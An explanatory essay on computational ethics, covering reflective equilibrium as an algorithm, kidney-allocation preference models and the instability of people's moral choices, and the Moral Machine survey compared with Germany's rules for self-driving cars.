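# Normative and social questions that computational ethics cannot answer

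## What is computational ethics, and what does it set out to do?

Computational ethics is the study of ethics in algorithmic terms. Researchers write moral theories, and theories of how people arrive at moral judgements, as procedures exact enough for a computer to run. They hope to build machines that behave better and to describe human morality more precisely. Awad, Levine and colleagues gave the programme its present form in *Computational ethics* (2022), a paper whose 20 authors work in psychology, philosophy, computer science, economics, law and a few neighbouring fields.

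Descriptive ethics is the study of what people believe, judge and do in moral matters, and psychologists do most of it. Normative ethics, which is mostly done by philosophers, is the study of what is actually right or wrong. A survey might find that most people would lie to spare a friend's feelings, but whether the lie is permissible is a normative question. Machine ethics is the study of how to build ethical decision-making into computers and robots, and it predates the 2022 programme. According to Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, Mitchell Waldrop called for it in *AI Magazine* in 1987, and a scientific society for AI research held a workshop on it in 2005. Génova and colleagues treat "machine ethics" and "computational ethics" as synonyms. Awad and colleagues use "computational ethics" more broadly, to include the study of human judgement.

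Awad and colleagues model computational ethics on David Marr's approach to vision. In *Vision* (1982), Marr set out to explain sight as a process that turns light reaching the eye into a description of objects. He wanted to state that process exactly enough to write it in mathematics and then program it. Awad and colleagues credit this approach with machines that can pick out street signs and tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, and with a more detailed understanding of human vision, as engineers and psychologists borrowed from each other. They propose to do the same for ethics, where the input is a described case and the output is a verdict, a score or a ranking. Any algorithm that turns one into the other is a model of moral judgement, whether it is a handwritten set of rules or a network that has learned from examples.

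The analogy is weaker when results have to be checked. An engineer can check a vision program's output against whether the lesion is in fact malignant, but nobody has a comparable check for the verdict that a ventilator should go to the younger of two patients. Researchers can compare that verdict with what people say, which tests the descriptive half of the programme but leaves the normative half in dispute.

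### Kidney allocation

Awad and colleagues return most often to the example of kidney allocation. US surgeons transplanted 27,573 kidneys in 2025, 21,052 from deceased donors and 6,521 from living ones, and more than 90,000 people were still waiting, according to *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026) by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a nonprofit that helps to run the system. In 2024, 3,743 adults left the waiting list because they died and 4,901 because they had become too sick for a transplant, as Lentine, Smith and colleagues report in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. When a kidney from a deceased donor becomes available, a recovery organisation enters its details into a national computer system, which lists possible recipients in order of priority. The order depends mainly on how long a candidate's kidneys have been failing.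 The candidate's transplant team must accept or decline quickly, and if it declines, the offer goes to the hospital with the next candidate, as ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026) explains. Living donors can also take part in a kidney exchange, in which a donor who does not match their own relative gives to a stranger, and the relative gets a kidney from someone else's donor.

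An obvious rule for a kidney exchange is to arrange as many transplants as possible. But several sets of matches may reach the same maximum while giving kidneys to different people, in which case the program needs another criterion for choosing among them.

### Reflective equilibrium and its computational version

Awad and colleagues use reflective equilibrium to find such grounds and keep them consistent. John Rawls described this method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. One starts with considered judgements, which are those a person makes when reasonably well informed, calm and with nothing to gain from the answer, and then looks for general principles that would account for them. If a principle and a judgement conflict, one or the other has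 to change. Someone who holds that lying is always wrong, but who would lie to save a life, can add an exception to the principle or give up the judgement about the case. The process ends, at least for a while, when principles and judgements fit together. In the narrow form of the method, one only makes the initial judgements more coherent. In the wide form, which Rawls preferred, one also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and may give up any of the initial judgements. Whether this kind of coherence justifies a moral view is a separate question.

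The computational version also moves back and forth between principles and intuitions, but researchers write the principles as formulas or code and summarize the intuitions as statistics from representative samples of experts and the public.

In a kidney exchange, the work would have roughly three steps. Researchers first formalise a principle, such as maximising the number of transplants, as an optimisation problem that a computer can solve. This exposes gaps that are easy to miss when the principle is stated in words, such as how to break ties. Next they measure people's intuitions by asking which features of a patient should count (urgency, say) and which should not (race), then showing them pairs of imaginary patients and asking who should get the kidney. They use the choices to estimate how much weight people give to each feature, and the program can use those weights to break ties.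 Finally, they run the rule on test cases, such as toy examples, extreme cases, real records or simulations, and check the output for errors and bias.

Awad and colleagues consider a case in which the resulting rule favours patients in good general health. Poorer patients tend to have more additional illnesses, so the rule gives them lower priority, which is probably not what people meant when they said that health should count. Researchers then adjust the rule, or conclude that the intuition behind it was mistaken, and test again. They keep testing after the system is in use, because its surroundings change and some algorithms continue to learn.

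The procedure has no rule for which side should give way. In 2016 Germany set up a commission on the ethics of self-driving cars, which ruled that a car must not use people's ages to decide whom to save. Surveys found that the public would typically spare the young over the old. Awad and colleagues cite this conflict but do not resolve it. They suggest two ways to narrow such gaps. One is to give people more information, since few know, for example, how unpleasant dialysis is. The other is to program the machine with what people would think if they were free of ignorance, confusion and bias, but somebody would then have to decide which of the public's opinions are biases.

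The computational version also differs from Rawls's in who does the reflecting. In Rawls's version, one person holds both the judgements and the principles and can revise either. In the computational version, survey respondents supply the judgements and researchers supply the principles. A researcher can drop a principle but can hardly revise a respondent's judgement for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for philosophers who build their theories on the public's judgements.

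How much someone must settle before the method can run at all became clearer when Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, wrote the traditional version as a computer program. The program stores a person's commitments, which are sentences that the person accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. It scores each combination with a weighted sum:

Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness

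Account is the fit between theory and commitments. Systematicity is higher when few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness is how far the imaginary thinker has kept their initial commitments. The weights on the three add up to one. The program finds the best-scoring theory for the current commitments, then the best-scoring commitments for that theory, and alternates until nothing changes, which always happens eventually. From 500 random starting points, 95% of runs ended at the highest possible score. In one worked example, however, two incompatible theories scored equally well, and the program reached one of them by random choice. The weights in these runs (0.35, 0.55 and 0.10) came from Beisbart and colleagues, and a heavier weight on faithfulness would have made the thinker more conservative.

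In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled communities in which every member was guaranteed to reach a reflective equilibrium. They found it surprisingly difficult to get a whole community to converge on a small number of equilibria. This is a difficulty for Awad and colleagues, whose goal is the "most coherent, justified, and widely acceptable ethical system for AI".

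The idea has nevertheless spread. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends wide reflective equilibrium as a guide for aligning language models with human values. *Attributing Responsibility in AI-Induced Incidents* (2024) uses the name "computational reflective equilibrium" for a different procedure, which looks for the most coherent way to assign responsibility after an AI accident and leaves the final judgement to humans. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) cautions that an optimiser looks for the best solution to an objective someone has already specified, whereas a person seeking reflective equilibrium revises the principles and judgements themselves. This caution applies to all such work. In Beisbart and colleagues' program, for example, commitments and theories change freely, but the scoring formula stays fixed.

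### Universalisation as an algorithm

Engineers can train a system to imitate human choices if they have enough examples. But a new epidemic may create dilemmas with no close precedent, and a system that only matches past judgements then has few relevant examples to draw on. For such cases, Awad and colleagues want to give machines the reasoning that people use. One of their examples is universalisation, which Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) turned into a formula in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*.

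Many people think it is wrong not to vote, although a single vote almost never matters. When asked why, they are likely to reply, "What if everybody did that?" Taken literally, this reasoning would also make it wrong to become a dentist, since society would collapse if everybody did. Levine and colleagues therefore assume that people are asking what would happen if everybody *felt free* to do it. Most people don't want to be dentists, so nothing terrible would happen if everybody felt free to become one.

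The algorithm has three steps. Count the people who would do the act if they felt free to, and call this number n. Estimate how well things would go for everyone if all of them did it, U(n), and if nobody did, U(0). Then convert the difference into the probability that a person will judge the act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp[τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β])

Here τ sets how strongly the difference in outcomes affects the judgement, and β sets which way people lean when the outcomes are about equal.

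In one example, a lake's fish can survive if up to seven people use a powerful new hook. John wants to use it and knows that nobody else will. If only three people would like to use the hook, letting them all do so does no harm, so U(3) is about the same as U(0), and both can be set to zero. If ten would like to, letting them all do so would empty the lake, so U(10) can be set to −1. With illustrative values of τ = 4 and β = −2, the probability that someone judges John's act acceptable is 0.88 in the first case and 0.12 in the second, even though his act and its harmless result are the same in both. A model based only on the actual consequences of one more person using the hook would treat his act as acceptable both times.

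The experiments support this for some people. 76% of participants found John's act acceptable when none of the other 19 vacationers at the lake was interested in the hook, compared with 44% when all of them were. A further test examined whether participants were simply following the example of neighbours who held back. In it, all the neighbours were interested but abstained out of loyalty to traditional fishing, and only the danger to the fish varied. Acceptance was 93% without a danger point and 51% with one.

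Those figures are averages. When Levine and colleagues showed each participant six different values of n, 55% approved of John's act every time and 18% never did. The remaining 27% changed their answer with n, and the researchers fitted their formula only to this group. They do not present universalisation as the main way people make moral judgements, and they tested it mostly on problems with a danger point of this kind. Their participants were paid online workers, and in the first of the lake experiments they excluded 394 of 1,000 for failing the control questions.

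The formula also can't be applied until someone chooses which rule to evaluate. John's act falls under the rule "anyone may use the hook", but also under "anyone named John may use the hook", and the second is harmless however many fishermen want to use the hook. Levine and colleagues in effect chose the rule themselves in their experiments, and they list the choice of rule among their open problems.

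### What the founders concede

Awad and colleagues say that their programme is "not currently well equipped" for questions outside the overlap of ethics and computation. They place much of the debate over which AI regulations are just or effective outside its scope. They consider who decides whether a machine's behaviour is acceptable a key question, but largely leave it to political philosophy. They also ask, without answering, what a computational framework can do when genuine values conflict and have no common measure, as when the greatest good for all competes with what someone owes to a close relative.

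They also worry that the emphasis on algorithms may lead researchers to neglect or abandon moral standards that are hard to formalise. To some extent this has already happened. Génova and colleagues observe that machine ethics has drawn mainly on duty-based theories, which look like programs, and utilitarian ones, which look like cost-benefit calculations. It has ignored virtue ethics, which starts from what a good person is like. This last claim may be slightly too strong, since Awad and colleagues mention attempts to formalise virtue and moral character.

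Another acknowledged limitation is that the researchers mostly come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The institutions listed on the 2022 paper are all in North America and Western Europe. Solutions that appeal to these researchers may not suit the rest of the world, and their first choices about whom to consult and which conflicts to study can shape every later tool.

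The paper looks for help from anthropology, sociology, law, psychology and political science, on the grounds that customs, institutions and history shape ethics and that computation is only part of the picture. At least in anthropology's case, however, this help is conditional, because the paper treats cultural traits and biases as relevant to computational ethics only when researchers embed them in mathematical models. An anthropologist might object that this condition accepts the field's findings but leaves out the reasons they are hard to model.

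### Three kinds of limit

These concessions are not all of one type, and they call for different remedies. Kidney allocation supplies a plain example of each.

Some limits come from immature methods. Doctors cannot predict exactly how long a kidney will last in a particular patient, but more records and better statistics should reduce the error. Similarly, broader surveys would give a less Western picture of what people think about allocation.

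Others come from a missing value premise. Lentine and colleagues report that among adults who received a kidney from a deceased donor in 2017–2019, 82.5% of those aged 18 to 34 were alive with a working transplant five years later, compared with 66.1% of those aged 65 or older. To conclude that the young should go first, someone has to add the premise that years of use from a kidney matter more than, for example, years already spent waiting for one. Even perfect survival figures would not supply that premise. Génova and colleagues make the general point that calculation can find the means to an end but cannot determine which ends are worth pursuing, and that the weights used to combine several values into one score are rather arbitrary.

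The third source of limits is missing authority. An answer may be well supported and still bind nobody, because the person who has it lacks legitimacy, the standing to decide for others. US laboratories used to estimate kidney function with formulas that took race into account, which affected the waiting time of some transplant candidates. In January 2023 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the national allocation rules, began to correct those candidates' waiting times, and Black patients then had the largest gains in deceased-donor transplant rates. A statistician could have worked out the same corrections years earlier, and been right that fairness required them, but would have had no authority to apply them to the waiting list.

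## How well do computational models capture the moral judgements people make?

Computational ethics needs measurements of people's intuitions, both to describe human morality and to supply one side of computational reflective equilibrium. Many of these measurements come from preference elicitation, which infers what people value from their answers to structured choices. The resulting models do well on the usual test, which is predicting answers that were not used to fit them. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fitted a separate model to each of 55 people who had chosen between pairs of imaginary kidney patients, using 70% of each person's answers. On the other 30%, a simple weighted-sum model picked the same patient as the person about nine times in ten, compared with half the time for guessing. But this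 test assumes that each answer is the person's settled view, and people do not always give the same answer when they see the same pair again.

### Fitting a preference model

The answers came from two surveys reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). In the larger survey, participants saw descriptions of two patients side by side and chose which one should get the only available kidney. Each description gave five features: years of life expected from the transplant, number of elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, weekly work hours after the transplant and level of obesity.

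To turn such choices into a model, researchers suppose that the person gives each patient a score, which is the value of each feature multiplied by a weight, all added together. The Bradley-Terry model then converts the gap between the two scores into a probability:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(score of A − score of B)])

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a wide gap gives one close to 0 or 1. A computer searches for the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable.

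Suppose someone's weights are 0.1 per year of life gained, 0.4 per dependent and 0.2 per year of waiting, and they ignore the other two features. These weights are invented, but the patients are from the survey. In one pair, patient A would gain 20 years, has two dependents and has waited five years, while patient B would gain five years, has no dependents and has waited three. The scores are 3.8 and 1.1, so the model predicts a 94% chance that the person chooses A. In another pair, A would gain ten years, has one dependent and has waited five years, while B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three. The scores are 2.4 and 2.6, so the chance of choosing A is 45%.

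*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) sets out what researchers commonly assume when they estimate a person's moral preferences from survey answers. They assume that the person's weights stay the same from one question to the next, and that the survey shows everything the person uses to decide (complete information). They also assume that each feature adds to the score separately (additive independence), so that a dependent counts for as much when the patient is 70 as when the patient is 30. Finally, they assume that any randomness left in the answers is small. The method does not assume that people are utilitarians, since someone can give a negative weight to a patient's past crimes.

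### Asking the same question again

Boerstler and colleagues designed their surveys to test whether people's answers are stable. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for the other, and invited each of them to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients per session. Every session included the same six pairs (shown twice per session in the larger study), with the order of patients and features shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice. Many people dropped out, and the results are based on the 19 and 52 participants who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers.

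Stability is the share of a participant's answers to a repeated pair that favoured the patient they chose more often, so it cannot fall below 50%. Three of the repeated pairs in each study were meant to be easy, like the first example above. On these, about 99% of answers favoured the same patient, and average stability was 99% or more. On the controversial pairs, which divided participants, average stability was between 86% and 90%. In the second example above, which is one of these, 53% of answers favoured patient A and stability was 86%. Boerstler and colleagues say that participants changed their answers to controversial pairs around 10–18% of the time, although the averages they list for individual pairs imply 10–14%. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs, and some split their answers to a pair evenly.

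Even these figures may overstate how consistent people are. Someone with a stability of 86% goes against their usual choice 14% of the time. If their answers are independent, asking them the same question twice would produce two different answers about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Response times suggest that carelessness doesn't explain why participants sometimes went against their usual choice. They took longer when they did so on all three controversial pairs in the larger study. For the pair with 53% support for A, they averaged 13.7 seconds when going against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when making it. Participants could also correct a choice before confirming it, and they did so less than 2% of the time.

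Difficulty is a better explanation. Boerstler and colleagues inferred how hard each choice was from the gap between the two patients' scores in the participant's own fitted model, rather than asking participants how hard it felt. On the controversial pairs, people's answers were less stable when the gap was small (the correlation between gap and stability was 0.43). This is slightly circular, because the scores were fitted to all of a participant's answers, and inconsistent answers to a pair pull its two scores together. But Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, fitted the scores only to pairs outside the repeated set and found the same link in a much larger sample.

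In a different analysis, Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people change their whole way of deciding between sessions. They fitted a new model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, compared with about 88% for an imaginary participant who followed one fixed rule perfectly. The researchers take this gap as evidence that people do change how they decide. But the imaginary participant also never wavers on close calls, so ordinary noise could account for some of the gap.

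More surprisingly, models of two different people agreed on 73–75% of pairs, only about six percentage points less than models built from two sessions with the same person. This comparison probably understates how much people agree with themselves, because the models of different people each used all of a person's sessions and so contained less noise than models built from a single session.

People also change their judgements about dilemmas that don't involve kidneys. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked participants about the same sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing others, three times, six to eight days apart. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8–20% of participants switched between saying that the person should sacrifice the others and saying that they should not.

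### Shortcuts in place of sums

A weighted sum also poorly describes the way many people reason. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public. They asked each to imagine sitting on a hospital committee and to explain their choices between patients, including two pairs on which Boerstler and colleagues' participants had often changed their answers.

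Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. One cared whether a patient had dependents but not whether there was one or two, whereas in a weighted sum the second dependent adds as much as the first. Another participant looked at years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Four gave each patient points for the features in their favour. Weights also shifted with context. One participant gave waiting time more weight when the two patients were otherwise similar, which additive independence rules out.

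Four people changed their minds during the interview. One first said that work hours should not matter, but then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Six were unsure of their judgements, which some said might change with more information about the patients. A survey would have recorded that one participant chose patient A, but not that they added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

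However, when the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that giving features weights and adding them up was closest to what they did, although they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation given to an interviewer may not be what drove the choice. They also asked each person about only three pairs.

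### Relationships and intention

Complete information is easiest to achieve when a survey is about strangers and its designer has written everything there is to know about them. But most moral judgements are about people who have some relationship to each other. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (2025) collects examples from earlier research. People tend to accept cruel remarks about someone's weight from a parent but not from a colleague. They may also condemn a refusal to help a relative but excuse the same refusal between a seller and a customer.

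Researchers can model the effect of relationships on moral judgement if they include it. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, first asked 423 people in the US about the care, reciprocity, hierarchy and mating they expect in relationships such as those between siblings, housemates and romantic partners. In a second study with 1,320 participants, these expectations very precisely predicted how wrong people would find an act within a particular relationship. A model fitted to choices between strangers may therefore fail when the people know each other.

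What someone would do and what they would condemn are also separate things to model. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe experiments in which people could earn extra money by accepting extra electric shocks, either for themselves or for a stranger. A simple formula described the choices best:

V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here V is the value of the more harmful option, Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ is the person's aversion to harm. A person with a κ of 0.75 wants more than three units of money for each extra shock. On average, κ was higher when the shocks went to the stranger, so people demanded more money to hurt someone else than to be hurt themselves.

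In a related task, participants judged how blameworthy other people's choices were. Blame rose with the pain a choice caused and fell with the profit it earned, so judgements and choices seem to involve similar calculations. But the two can differ, as when hypocrites condemn others for what they do themselves. Yu and colleagues also list intention and character as possible inputs to a model of moral judgement. The kidney surveys cannot measure the effect of intention, because the participant is the only person acting in them.

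### Judgement with limited time and attention

Whether people consider intention at all depends partly on how much else they have to think about. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, cite studies in which adults under mental load judged more like young children, giving more weight to an act's outcome and less to the intention behind it. Their own paper is theoretical. It treats moral reasoning as a computation on a limited budget, which a person can spend on breadth (how many people and relationships to consider separately) or on depth (how many steps ahead to trace the consequences). In their simplest model, the two have to satisfy

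αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

where b is breadth, H is depth, B is the budget, and α, β and p set the costs. If α, β and p are all 1 and the budget is 12, someone who tracks two things can look five steps ahead, while someone who tracks four can look only two steps ahead.

The same values can lead to different verdicts depending on how many steps ahead the decision-maker looks. In one example, a moderator of an online network must decide whether to sanction only two extremists or also the person who connects them to two moderates. Sanctions reduce polarisation immediately but cause resentment, which spreads. By the model's measure of welfare, sanctioning all three is better if the moderator looks two steps ahead, but sanctioning only the extremists is better if the moderator looks ten steps ahead.

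On this account, a participant who gives the kidney to A on Monday and to B on Thursday may have the same values on both days but less attention to spare on one of them. Kanwal and colleagues argue against building machines that directly imitate human judgements, because the machines may copy the effects of human limits along with the values. They would rather build systems whose moral reasoning becomes broader and deeper as their computing capacity grows.

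### Moral change or noise?

A modeller would like to know whether people change their answers because they are tired or because their views have changed. Keswani and colleagues tried to distinguish the two in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They offered participants five sessions and analysed the 404 who completed at least three, out of 1,227 who had passed the attention checks. Average rates of change on the repeated pairs ranged from 6% to 20%.

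They sorted participants by how consistently each person repeated their answers and by how closely the models fitted to that person's successive sessions agreed. Of the participants, 147 were stable on both measures, 153 were unstable on both, and the rest were stable on only one. They split each measure at the median, so "unstable" only means less stable than the typical participant.

People who repeated their answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Those who were unstable on both measures kept using many features and changing the weights. A smaller group of 55 gave inconsistent answers on individual pairs, but their overall pattern of weights stayed much the same.

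These patterns have more than one explanation. Someone who uses fewer features by the fifth session may be tired and making less effort, or may have worked out what they care about. Someone who keeps using many may not have formed a view yet, or may think a decision about a kidney deserves that much thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from records of choices which explanation is true of a given person, because the records do not include the person's reasons.

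Unstable people are harder to predict. A neural-network version of the Bradley-Terry model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also grew with the number of questions since the training session.

### Would better methods fix this?

More data and better models can solve part of the problem. If someone picks patient A 86% of the time and the lapses are random, the majority of five answers will be A about 98% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues therefore recommend repeated surveys for decisions as serious as who gets a kidney, and consider a single session adequate where people's preferences are clear. But repetition only helps if the person has one settled view. If their view changed halfway through, an average mixes the old view with the new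 one.

Richer models have so far improved explanation more than prediction. Cousins and colleagues replaced the fixed weight on each feature with a learned curve, which can include thresholds and depend on another feature. In one participant's model, the step from no dependents to one counted for much more than the step from one to two, and years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. A standard weighted sum missed both patterns but was still 76% accurate for this person, against 78% for the richer model. Across all participants in the larger study, the figures were 89% and 90%. The gain was larger, from 85% to 89%, on simulated people who followed known shortcuts.

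The gain may be small partly because there is little left to predict. If someone gives their usual answer to a pair 86% of the time, a model that sees only the two patients' features can be right at most 86% of the time over many repetitions of that pair.

Another approach is active learning, in which software uses the answers so far to choose the most informative next question. These questions tend to be close calls, where people also waver most. In the 2024 simulations by Keswani and colleagues, active learning often performed well when each patient had five features. With ten features and a simulated participant who changed their mind after 20 or 30 questions, it did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse, because it still relied on answers that no longer matched the participant's views.

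Asking people for their reasons looks more promising, since a participant may say they were tired. But the question can also affect the judgements it is meant to measure. Of the four interviewees who changed their minds, at least two did so when the interviewer asked them to explain why a feature mattered.

### Which answer counts?

Suppose a participant gives the kidney to A in three sessions and to B in the last two. Following the majority of answers would record a preference for A, while following the latest would record B. Some methods give recent choices more weight, while others treat inconsistent answers as noise and try to limit their influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that the choice of method should depend on whether the change was "legitimate", as when someone has reflected further, or arbitrary, as when they were tired.

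Better measurement could often establish why a participant's answers changed. It might show that the participant was rested, had thought about the matter and had stopped caring about dependents. But concluding that the later answer should count also requires the premise that judgements made after reflection deserve more weight than first reactions. This is plausible, and Rawls's considered judgements depend on something similar, but it is a value premise that extra sessions would not establish. It is also open to challenge, because a person who was moved by a patient's children at first but not after 200 comparisons may have become less sensitive rather than wiser.

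*Bounded Morality* ranks ways of reasoning by how far their results fall short of what an unlimited reasoner would achieve. But the ranking depends on a formula for welfare that Kanwal and colleagues take as given, and they say they are not arguing for any particular values.

Another option is to ask participants which of their answers they stand by. This is probably the best policy for a tool that only advises the person it learned from, even though some people will endorse A one week and B the next. It is less convincing when the decision affects other people. Boerstler and colleagues point out that some participants may change their answers because they are indifferent between the two patients. Their answers then contain no error to correct, and a perfect model of them would rate the two patients equally. But the outcome matters to both patients and only one can have the kidney, so somebody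 still has to choose how to break the tie.

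## Can a record of what people judge show what is right?

Even if researchers built a model that predicted exactly what each person would judge, its predictions would still be facts about people. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be the case without explaining the step. Many philosophers take this to show that factual premises alone never yield an "ought", and that an argument with a moral conclusion also needs a premise about value.

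### The missing premise

For a self-driving car that follows a model trained on survey answers, the argument might go like this:

1. In a survey, most people chose to save a child rather than an elderly person.
2. A model trained on the survey predicts such choices accurately.
3. For the accident that is about to happen, the model predicts that most people would save the child.
4. Therefore the car ought to save the child.

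The first three statements are factual, and all of them could be true even if the fourth were false. To make the argument valid, someone has to add the premise that a car ought to do whatever most people in the survey would choose.

This premise could justify discrimination as well as saving children. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point to smaller studies of similar dilemmas in which many people put compatriots before foreigners, and some discriminated by race, social class or disability. If line 1 contained those answers, the premise would justify a car that made the same choices. Savulescu and colleagues think it obvious that policymakers should ignore a preference for saving one's own ethnic group, however strong it is. Anyone who agrees needs a narrower premise, perhaps that a car ought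 to follow the majority unless the majority is prejudiced. Deciding what counts as prejudice requires another value judgement.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies Hume's point to every method that trains AI on human choices. Someone who chooses answer A over answer B may be expressing a deep commitment or a passing whim, conforming, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence how the AI behaves later. The record is the same in each case, so Spizzirri concludes that no amount of behavioural data can resolve the ambiguity.

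This conflates two problems. Repeated surveys and interviews can help show whether a choice was a whim. Hume's point is about whether a sincere and stable commitment is also correct, and more data of the same kind will not settle that.

Some designers assume that a person has a utility function, a single scale on which every outcome has a value, and use data only to estimate it. Spizzirri calls this a normative commitment disguised as a modelling choice. That seems right once a machine acts on the estimate. But a psychologist can fit a weighted sum to someone's choices between kidney patients merely to predict the person's next choice, without implying that anyone ought to follow the formula.

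The "trap" of the title combines Hume's gap with two other problems: values may have no common measure, and AI may change the world so much that concepts such as consent no longer mean what they did in training. Spizzirri argues that a system falls into the trap when its values stop developing, and recommends systems whose values never become fixed. This remedy does little for Hume's gap because, as Spizzirri grants, new behavioural data do not justify a norm merely by being more recent. The gap is also not unique to machine learning, since a committee of philosophers needs a value premise too. Spizzirri concedes that the argument does not prove that every fixed set of values must fail, and that fixed values are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor.

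### The Moral Machine and the German rules

The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. Visitors see 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car cannot avoid killing, and choose who dies. According to *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), 12 of the dilemmas test the victims' age, gender, fitness, social status, number and species (people or pets), with two dilemmas for each, and the last is random. The dilemmas also vary in whether the car has to swerve, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The designers left out the option of slowing down and stopping because they wanted visitors to face a hard choice. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, but its visitors were volunteers, not representative samples of those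 places.

For each feature, the researchers calculated how much more likely visitors were to spare characters with one attribute than characters with the opposite one, averaging over the other features. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) reports that the chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for the young than for the old.

Germany's ethics commission on self-driving cars had by then reached a different view. Its 14 members included lawyers, engineers, ethicists, car-industry executives and a bishop. They heard outside experts, but Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine researchers, has complained that they gave citizens no chance to voice their preferences. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out 20 rules. The ninth bars "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender, or physical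 or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. Germany included a similar ban in its 2021 law on autonomous driving.

| What Moral Machine visitors preferred to spare | Gap | What the German rules require |
|---|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 | The same |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | Programming to reduce injuries in general "may be justifiable", but nobody may offset one victim against another |
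| The young over the old | 0.49 | No distinction |
| Pedestrians who cross legally over those who do not | 0.35 | No specific rule |
| People of high social status over people of low status | 0.35 | No distinction, if status is a personal feature |
| The fit over the unfit | 0.16 | No distinction |
| Women over men | 0.12 | No distinction |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | People who create the risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved |
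| Whoever is not in the car's path, by staying on course | 0.06 | No specific rule |

The Commission openly relies on a value premise of its own, that the protection of individuals comes before "all other utilitarian considerations". Someone could reject this premise, but the survey's figures don't refute it. The Commission's rules also don't show that the survey misreported what people think.

The Commission also doubted that anyone could program a good general rule in advance for choosing between one life and another. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable, and a court decides culpability afterwards in light of the circumstances.

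The conflict over age may be smaller than the table suggests, because the Moral Machine's dilemmas gave visitors no way to say that age should not count. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020), whose surveys Paulo and colleagues describe, asked people directly how cars should be programmed. When people could choose only between saving children and saving the elderly, 96.1% chose the children. When they could also choose to treat both equally, 77.3% did. The equality option was the only one that did not mention killing, which probably made it more attractive. But in a second survey with more balanced wording, 61.1% still wanted cars to treat the young and the old equally. Only 17.9% wanted equal treatment when the choice was between saving more people and saving fewer. On both points, these American respondents were fairly close to the German rules.

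*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, reports contrary data from the Moral Machine. After the dilemmas, 585,531 visitors used sliders to show how much each feature should matter. The midpoint meant equal treatment, but the answers clearly favoured the young. However, each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own earlier choices, and Paulo and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to contradict themselves. So even line 1 of the argument depends on how researchers put the question.

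### The critics and a defence

John Harris (2019) rejects the whole project in *The Immoral Machine*. On Harris's reading, the researchers want to find out what the public prefers, claim popular acceptance for it, treat that acceptance as moral permission and then program cars to kill accordingly. Harris likens this to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) also objected, in a letter to *Nature* titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) raises a related objection to tests that score an algorithm by how closely it matches the average survey answer. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, such tests treat a sociological fact as the right answer, which is a logical fallacy.

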